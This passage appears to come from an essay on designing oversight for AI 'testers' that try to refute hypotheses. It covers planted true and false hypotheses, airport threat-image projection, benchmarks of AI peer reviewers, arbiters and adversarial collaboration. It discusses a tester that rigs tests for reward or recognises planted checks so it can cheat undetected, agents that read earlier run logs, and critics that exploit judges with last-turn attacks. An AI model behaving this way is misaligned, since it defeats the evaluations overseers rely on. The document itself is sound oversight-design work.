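The third step has to cover everything the tester does, because a tester that runs 20 tests and reports one would look fair if the laboratory examined only the reported test. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes a similar point about scientific results produced with generative AI. It argues that a convincing result is evidence only if such results rarely appear when the claim is false. It recommends measuring how often they appear by running the whole analysis, including the rule for selecting what to report, on a case where the effect is absent. A tester claims that a hypothesis is false, so the matching case is a true hypothesis.

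The laboratory needs both kinds of plant, as three simple testers show:

| Tester | Planted truths refuted | Planted falsehoods refuted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Fails everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Sets the fair test from the earlier examples | 5% | 80% | 75 points |

If all the planted hypotheses are true, a tester that passes everything gets a perfect score. The score that Qian and colleagues used for HypoForge has this weakness. A tester that fails everything also gets a perfect score if all the planted hypotheses are false.

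### How many plants are enough?

If a tester refutes 5 of 50 planted truths, its measured false refutation rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. The tester could therefore be fair or very harsh. A tester with a true rate of 5% would refute five or more of the 50 about one time in ten.

A laboratory might decide to act only when a tester refutes at least six of the 50 planted truths. It would then wrongly flag a tester that refutes 5% of true hypotheses about 4% of the time. It would catch a tester that rigs one test in ten, and is otherwise fair, about 75% of the time. A handful of planted truths would be enough to detect a tester that refutes everything. Measuring a refutation rate near 10% to within about three percentage points takes roughly 400.

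These figures assume that the plants fail independently, so plants that share a density reader should count for less.

Planted hypotheses also use up experiments. If one hypothesis in ten is planted, and half of the planted ones are true, the tester must evaluate 1,000 hypotheses to get results on 50 true planted ones.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have had a cheap way to test security screeners with planted threats for at least twenty years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the machine immediately shows whether it was a fake. Under EU rules, screeners who spot too few of the fakes must take extra training.

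*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many fakes it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than from luck.

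About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. The recommended minimum is 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that took 214 fakes on average. More fakes were needed as screeners improved, because people who spot nearly everything are hard to rank. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 fakes, more than any screener had seen.

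Screeners who scored higher on the fakes also did better in covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with prohibited items in their bags. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in these tests, a lower rate than they achieved on the fakes. A laboratory should probably expect its plants to rank testers reasonably well but make all of them look better than they are.

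A fake bomb corresponds to a planted falsehood, since both are faults that the examiner should find. The airport had no equivalent of a planted truth, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. Its machines recorded how many ordinary bags the screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate.

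Airports also plant fake targets to keep screeners alert, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with artificial luggage in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. But in the paper's own comparison, planting targets did not improve detection over screening everything twice. Planted targets may therefore be more useful for measuring an examiner's performance than for improving it.

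People can also become harsher when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, describes an experiment in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, people started calling some purple ones blue. If a tester behaved like this, it would count smaller and smaller faults as refutations when the proposer improved and false hypotheses became rarer. Whether language models do this is an open question, but the possibility is a good reason to repeat the measurement whenever the proposer changes.

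### Where to find known truths

A laboratory that works with datasets can create hypotheses it knows to be true or false. It can make a hypothesis false by shuffling the data, as Huang and colleagues did for POPPER, or true by adding an artificial effect. For experiments, such hypotheses come from three main sources.

Simulated worlds give the most certain answers, because their designers wrote the laws. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five such worlds built at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each world imitates a field such as chemistry or genetics but obeys about five laws that don't hold on Earth. An AI system called Albert experiments with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours and then submits the laws it believes it has found. Running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found all five laws of the chemistry world. In the ecology,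 physics and genetics worlds, it never found more than three.

ARIA keeps the laws secret so that they don't end up in the training data of future models. That secrecy would also make them good test cases for measuring a tester's harshness. The tester could be given each law as a true hypothesis, and the same law with one detail changed as a false one. ARIA's own score counts correct laws but doesn't penalise invented ones. Rowstron and Chadha point out that a model with three correct laws and two false ones may score the same as a model that submits only the three correct ones.

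Several of these worlds are largely deterministic and their instruments don't break, so a tester that refutes true hypotheses by using a bad density reader or too few flasks would look harmless. To expose such a tester, the simulated laboratory would also have to include noise and faulty equipment, and let the tester choose between good and bad instruments.

Unpublished results come from the real world, and the tester can't look them up. For example, a laboratory could confirm with sixty flasks that a new compound slows B by 25%, tell nobody, and plant the claim a month later. Unpublished results are probably the best source, but also the most expensive, and each one stops being secret once the laboratory publishes it.

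Altering established findings takes far fewer resources. The laboratory changes the organism's name, the dose or the size of the effect in a textbook result. But the textbook was probably in the language model's training data, so the model may recognise the original result and answer from memory without testing anything.

### How plants can mislead

A tester that recognises the planted hypotheses can treat them fairly and still rig its other tests. Airport screeners commonly recognise the fake threats inserted into their X-ray images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the fakes from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would leave it. They judged 8% unrealistic when the machine had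 placed the threat inside a bag, and 65% when it had placed the threat among loose items in a tray.

AI agents may also go looking for the answers. In early runs of ARIA's experiment, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts when they had access to them. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, because old logs are relevant evidence, but they had to isolate the runs from each other.

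To check whether the tester can recognize plants, the laboratory can give another model everything the tester sees and ask it to pick them out. If it does better than chance, the tester might too. The laboratory can also copy the airport's covert tests by making a few plants with great care and comparing the tester's results on those with its results on routine plants. If the tester refutes 5% of the routine planted truths and 20% of the carefully made ones, it has probably learned to spot the routine ones. Plants also become less reliable with reuse. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, and scores still rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had learned to recognize the images.

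Known truths also tend to make fewer predictions than the hypotheses a laboratory wants to test, so they face fewer tests. If each test has a 5% chance of failing a true hypothesis, planted truths that face one test each will be refuted about 5% of the time, while a true hypothesis that faces ten has a 40% chance of refutation. The laboratory should therefore plant truths that make as many predictions as the proposer's hypotheses do. It should also report the rates for simple and bold claims separately, which requires 50 planted truths in each group.

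Finally, a "known" truth may be false. If 4 of the 50 planted truths are false, a fair tester that wrongly refutes 5% of true hypotheses will refute about three of those four and two of the other 46. Those five or six refutations will make its error rate appear to be about 11%. In a field like psychology, where many published findings fail to replicate, taking planted truths from journals without checking them would make almost any competent tester look harsh.

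Whenever the tester refutes a planted truth, someone else should repeat the experiment. If the tester refutes five of 50 planted truths, this adds only five experiments. Each planted truth also needs a statement of the conditions under which it holds. Otherwise, the tester and the laboratory will argue about whether it was supposed to hold at, for example, the calcium concentration in the tester's broth.

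### Errors planted in scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI systems that review papers. They used language models to insert 357 errors into 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. One blatant error changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in a paper's abstract. Each system reviewed altered copies of the papers as well as copies without added errors, so that the researchers could count false alarms. One system, a commercial-style review tool from Stanford, reviewed only the astrophysics papers.

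The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Two small models trained to review papers found less than 3%. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean copies were clearly false. This false-alarm rate is a share of objections, so it doesn't show how many papers received a false objection. On the 15 clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections with the one-sentence instruction, 12 of them false, and 69 with much longer instructions, nine of them false. The false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13% even though the number of false objections fell. If one false objection were enough to reject a paper, those nine could lead to the rejection of as many as nine of the 15 papers.

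A clean copy is also a weaker control than a true hypothesis. It is the paper as posted and may contain its authors' own mistakes, so somebody has to decide whether a reviewer's objection to it is right. Zubeldia and colleagues gave most of these decisions to panels of language models. The models agreed closely on whether a reviewer had found a planted error, with correlations of at least 0.90, but much less on whether a general objection to a clean copy was false, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.58. A true hypothesis doesn't require that judgement, because any refutation within its scope is wrong.

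The reviewers also didn't run new experiments, so the benchmark can't show whether a tester favors underpowered tests. But its grading of errors is worth copying. For the claim that a compound slows growth by "at least 20%", a laboratory could plant compounds that slow it by 0%, 10% and 18%, where the claim is false, and by 22%, 25% and 40%, where it is true. The results would show whether a tester is harsh only in close cases or everywhere.

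### What the measured rate can justify

The mildest response to a harsh tester is to give its refutations less weight. If a tester refutes 80% of planted falsehoods and 10% of planted truths, a refutation multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is false by eight. A refuted hypothesis that started at even odds then has an 11% chance of being true. With only 50 planted truths, the rate at which the tester refutes truths is uncertain enough that this chance could be anywhere from 4% to 22%, and a cautious laboratory would use 22%. The laboratory can make this adjustment without accusing the tester of anything, so it can do so before it has planted enough hypotheses to justify a penalty.

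The second response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a refutation. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, show a possible drawback in a related task. They had AI agents search for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as how often an image generator draws orange cats. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns the agents reported were false. A stricter statistical filter reduced that share to around the 10% target, but the agents also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. A second method recovered some of the lost discoveries by adjusting the filter to the number of patterns the agents had actually tested.

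A laboratory that raises its threshold for refutation should therefore expect to miss more false hypotheses, and it can use the planted ones to measure how many. A higher threshold helps if the tester relies on weak evidence, but not if it relies on a broken reader.

The third response is to penalise the tester for each planted true hypothesis it refutes. Suppose the tester earns one point per refutation, the arbiter catches no unfair tests, and one hypothesis in ten is a plant, half of them true. A fair test then earns more than a test that every hypothesis fails only if the penalty is above about 12 points. If the tester can recognise half of the plants and tests those fairly, the penalty has to exceed 23 points, and if it recognises them all, no penalty is large enough. Mislabelled plants are a serious problem with penalties this large, because a fair tester that correctly refutes a false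 hypothesis labelled as true loses the points it earned from a dozen other refutations.

The laboratory could instead base the whole reward on the plants. The tester would gain a point for refuting a planted falsehood, lose a point for refuting a planted truth, and get nothing for the proposer's hypotheses. If half the plants are true and half are false, a tester that uses the fair test averages 0.375 points per plant, while one that passes everything or fails everything averages zero. The tester then gains nothing by refuting K, and as long as it can't tell K from a plant, it does best to test K properly. But only one test in ten produces any reward, so training would take longer.

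## Who should rule on a disputed test?

A tester that gains nothing from K's failure can still propose a bad test by mistake, and a proposer that benefits if K survives will object to good ones. The calculations so far describe the arbiter who settles these disputes almost entirely by the chance of catching an unfair test. But an arbiter has to follow some procedure, and the parties will adapt to it.

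Before each experiment, the arbiter decides whether the test is fair (the admissibility ruling), and afterwards it decides what the result means (the interpretation ruling). The interpretation ruling should allow at least four answers: K is refuted, K survives, the result is inconclusive, or the test is void because something went wrong.

### Ruling before the result

Suppose an arbiter wrongly upholds half of all objections to fair tests and orders a repeat each time. If the proposer can see the result before objecting, it will object only when its hypothesis fails. A false hypothesis that passes a fair test 20% of the time will end up passing 33% of the time. If the proposer has to object before seeing the result, bad rulings still waste time, but the pass rate stays at 20%. The tester can abuse late objections too. If it gets half of all passes repeated, it will refute a true hypothesis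 9.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Some journals already rule in this order when they publish registered reports. Reviewers judge the question and the methods before the authors collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The format probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and scientists may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Still, the 96% rate is so high that some failed tests are almost certainly going unreported.

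In the same year, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues had 353 researchers rate registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. They scored the registered reports clearly higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. The reports may be more rigorous because careful scientists prefer the format, but the ratings show no sign that advance approval makes research less original.

Some faults show only in the result. Nobody could have ruled on OPERA's loose cable beforehand, because nobody knew about it. The arbiter can handle many such faults by listing in advance what would void the test, such as the antibiotic failing to slow B or the incubator's log showing the wrong temperature. If someone alleges a fault that isn't on the list, the person who investigates it shouldn't know whether K passed. The ruling must also cover every result that the fault affected. If the density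 reader was broken on Tuesday, the arbiter has to void Tuesday's passes as well as its failures.

### Rules and how to abuse them

Before the experiment, the tester should have to show that its test is fair, because it chose the test and knows most about it. After the experiment, anyone who alleges a fault should have to provide evidence. A proposer can abuse the first requirement by questioning the thermometer, then the balance, then the water, and demanding proof each time, so that the test never starts.

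Limiting the number of challenges prevents that. When professional tennis players could ask for an electronic review of a line call, they lost a challenge only if they were wrong, and usually had none left after three wrong challenges in a set. Suppose a proposer gets three challenges on these terms and is right 70% of the time. On average it will remove seven unfair tests before running out, compared with about two if every challenge counted against the limit. A tester can still exhaust the proposer's challenges by submitting borderline tests, because the proposer will lose many of those disputes.

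A large enough penalty for inadmissible tests will stop the tester from submitting them, but it may also make the tester avoid unusual designs that the arbiter might misunderstand. To help prevent this, the arbiter could give an opinion on a plan before the tester formally submits it. But the tester could use these opinions to find out which faults the arbiter misses, so each one should probably reduce the tester's reward slightly.

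The proposer also needs a right to reply. In the debate experiments, a reply restored most of a weakened judge's accuracy. But another critic learned to save its attack for the last turn, when nobody could answer, so the arbiter should ignore any new claim made in that turn.

An appeal to a slower and more expensive arbiter can correct bad rulings, but every loser will want to appeal. If a party gains one point for winning an appeal and loses f points for losing it, appealing benefits the party on average whenever its chance of winning is above f/(1 + f). A penalty of one point deters appeals with less than an even chance, and a penalty of three points deters those with less than a 75% chance. The higher penalty also leaves some bad rulings uncorrected, since a party with a 70% chance of winning won't appeal.

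### Rivals who design the test together

Some psychologists have settled on designing experiments jointly with their opponents, a method called adversarial collaboration. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez did this in the 1980s, with Edwin Locke as a third author. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out a protocol based on a similar collaboration.

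Their dispute concerned a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken and worried about social justice. People tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description, and if they avoided an ambiguous "and" that could mean bank tellers plus feminists. Daniel Kahneman disagreed. The two agreed to test the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", and Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

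Under the protocol, each side says beforehand which results would change its mind and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these statements, controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more. Different groups of people gave the estimates for each phrase:

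| Experiment | Other categories shown | Average estimate for "bank tellers" | Average estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design | One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's follow-up | None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's follow-up | Five | 14.3 | 22.8 |

Each follow-up favoured the person who proposed it, which is a good argument against letting one party choose all the tests. The limit of one follow-up each stopped the sequence from going on indefinitely. Together, the experiments also showed that the effect of the wording depended on whether people saw other categories, which none of the three had anticipated.

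The two men still disagreed about the explanation. Kahneman wrote that two of the experiments had conclusively rejected ambiguity as the cause, and Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT records the outcome as mixed. The error appeared for Linda, with no support for the ambiguity explanation, but not for a second character, James.

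Such stubbornness seems normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of these projects. About a third reported that beliefs had changed, and nobody said the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own. Almost all would take part again, although the survey reached only people whose projects were finished or nearly finished. So a laboratory can't wait for the losing party to concede.

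### What did the consciousness experiment refute?

An adversarial collaboration called Cogitate tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is essential to this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and that network is mainly at the back of the cortex. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, which leading supporters of both theories endorsed, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

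*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the first experiment. Teams with no stake in either theory showed 256 people clear images, such as faces and letters, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams recorded brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in 34 epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

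| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | In the prefrontal cortex too | Mainly at the back | The image's category was detectable in both places, but its orientation was clear only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | A prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | At the back, as long as the image | A prefrontal burst at the start but not at the end, and lasting activity at some electrodes at the back |
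| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for the image, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | The planned measure supported neither theory, and an exploratory one fitted workspace theory better |

The missing second burst was the most serious failure for workspace theory. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although some electrodes elsewhere did. The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony.

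Both sides then disputed what these failures had refuted. Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that too few electrodes had been in the right place. Only 12 were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Supporters of workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* that several results had confirmed their predictions, and that an experiment using only clearly visible images couldn't test the theory's main claims. Those claims concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

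An arbiter should treat the two excuses differently. Everyone knew before the experiment that the images would be visible, and Melloni and colleagues had planned a second experiment in which people would fail to notice some of them. The excuse is therefore a reason not to reject the whole theory, but it doesn't excuse the failed prediction about the second burst.

The complaint about electrodes is stronger. Doctors place them for medical reasons, so the researchers couldn't choose the coverage. The plan included a category for negative results that might be due to limitations of the methods. A minimum number of electrodes, set beforehand, would have helped to decide whether the missing synchrony belonged in that category. *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom* (2025) describes a threshold in another adversarial collaboration as somewhat arbitrary, and this number would be too.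 But both sides can accept such a number before they know whom it will help.

The plan gave some predictions more weight than others but had no formula for combining the results. Ferrante and colleagues call for one. Another consortium, Intrepid, has already committed to a Bayesian scheme for comparing theories, according to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026). Wald's scoring method could serve that purpose for K.

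Joint design also has drawbacks. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) objects that these projects take years, cost millions of dollars, cover only a few theories at a time and may not eliminate any. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) notes that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral claims. A proposer with a veto could deliberately push the design toward such tests, so it is better to let the proposer challenge a few tests and have the arbiter rule on each challenge.

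### Stating the hypothesis fairly

Some disputes arise because the critic attacks a claim that nobody made. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose a procedure for disagreements that experiments can't easily settle:

1. The critic and the theory's advocate identify the main points of disagreement.
2. The critic states the theory in its strongest form, under the advocate's supervision.
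3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they don't rest on misunderstandings.
4. The advocate answers with the theory's existing ideas, and the two repeat the last two steps as needed.
5. Either the advocate concedes that the theory needs new ideas, or the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has saved it.

A tester could easily borrow the second step by writing out the hypothesis and asking the proposer to approve the wording before any test. This would have exposed the disagreement about which broths the claim about K covers. McQueen and Müller use "strongest" to mean the version that is easiest to defend, but a tester rewarded for refutations would prefer the version that claims the most. A proposer could refuse to approve any wording, so the arbiter should settle the wording after one exchange.

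McQueen and Müller developed the template through two projects of their own, in which they swapped roles, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works for other people. A laboratory shouldn't copy the template's condition for success. Under the template, a collaboration hasn't yet succeeded if the advocate answers every objection easily, which encourages the critic to keep looking for faults. A laboratory should be willing to record that the objections were weak and move on.

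### Choosing the arbiter

An arbiter usually knows less about a dispute than either party does, so it may judge an argument by its length or confidence, as the judges did when trained critics exploited them. It may also favour one side, for instance because it runs on the same model as the proposer and finds the same arguments convincing.

An arbiter can have high overall accuracy and still favour one side. Suppose half of the disputed tests are fair. An arbiter that disallows every unfair test and 40% of the fair ones is right 80% of the time but strongly favours the proposer. One that admits every fair test and 40% of the unfair ones is equally accurate but favours the tester. The laboratory can measure how often the arbiter makes each kind of error by planting disputes to which it knows the answer. It can also submit the same dispute twice, with the arguments in the opposite order, and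 see whether the ruling changes.

| Arbiter | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist | No argument can sway it | It covers only faults that its author thought of |
| Language model | It can read any plan quickly and cheaply | A party in training can learn what persuades it |
| Human expert | Knows things that nobody wrote down | Slow, expensive and perhaps a rival of one party |
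| Mixed panel | Members can correct each other | It helps little if members make the same mistakes |

In VERITAS, the agents' verdicts were right slightly more often than the fixed rule's, but the agents had no reason to mislead anyone. A fixed rule becomes more attractive when the parties are trying to win.

People can protect themselves from some of their own biases. One arbiter surveyed by Isch and colleagues made sure she didn't know which experimental condition was which before she analysed the data, so that she could apply the agreed method without knowing which side it favoured.

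If three arbiters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If two of them run on the same model and always agree, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because the third can never outvote them. A panel of three copies of one language model would therefore add cost but little accuracy.

A sensible arrangement would apply the checklist first, use a language model for cases the checklist doesn't settle, and send appeals to a human expert. The expert should also review a random sample of rulings that nobody appealed, since a proposer won't appeal an unfair test if it hasn't noticed the fault.

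### A dispute about compound K

The scope declaration for K covers four listed broths, "all low in calcium". Suppose the tester wants to use one of them from a new supplier.

1. The tester writes out the hypothesis. The proposer notices that nobody has defined "low", and they agree on less than 20 mg of calcium per litre.
2. The tester plans thirteen flasks with K and thirteen without, at 37 °C. K will count as refuted if the slowing is significantly below 20%. Extra flasks will contain the antibiotic that slows B by about 25%, and the test is void if they show no clear slowing.
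3. The proposer uses one of its three challenges to object that the new broth may contain too much calcium. The tester has to show that it doesn't, and produces the supplier's data sheet, which says 12 mg per litre. The checklist finds no other fault, and the language model admits the test but tells the laboratory to freeze a sample of the broth. The proposer has two challenges left.
4. The flasks with K grow 6% slower, with an upper confidence limit of about 16%, and the antibiotic works as expected. The arbiter records a provisional refutation.
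5. The proposer claims that the data sheet is wrong. It now has to supply the evidence, so it pays for a measurement of the frozen sample. The technician, who doesn't know how K performed, finds 60 mg per litre.
6. The arbiter voids the refutation because the broth was outside the declared scope. It also voids every other result from that batch as a test of the hypothesis, including one that K passed. It refunds the cost of the measurement and fines the tester for relying on a false assumption.
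7. The tester appeals against the fine because it trusted the data sheet. A human chemist rules that the tester could have measured the calcium cheaply before the experiment, so the fine stands and the tester also pays the appeal fee.

The tester repeats the experiment with broth from the old supplier, after measuring the calcium. K slows growth by 27%, and the hypothesis survives. The earlier result stays on record as a sign that calcium may interfere with K. If the frozen sample had contained 12 mg of calcium per litre, as listed on the data sheet, the refutation would have stood and the proposer would have paid for the measurement.
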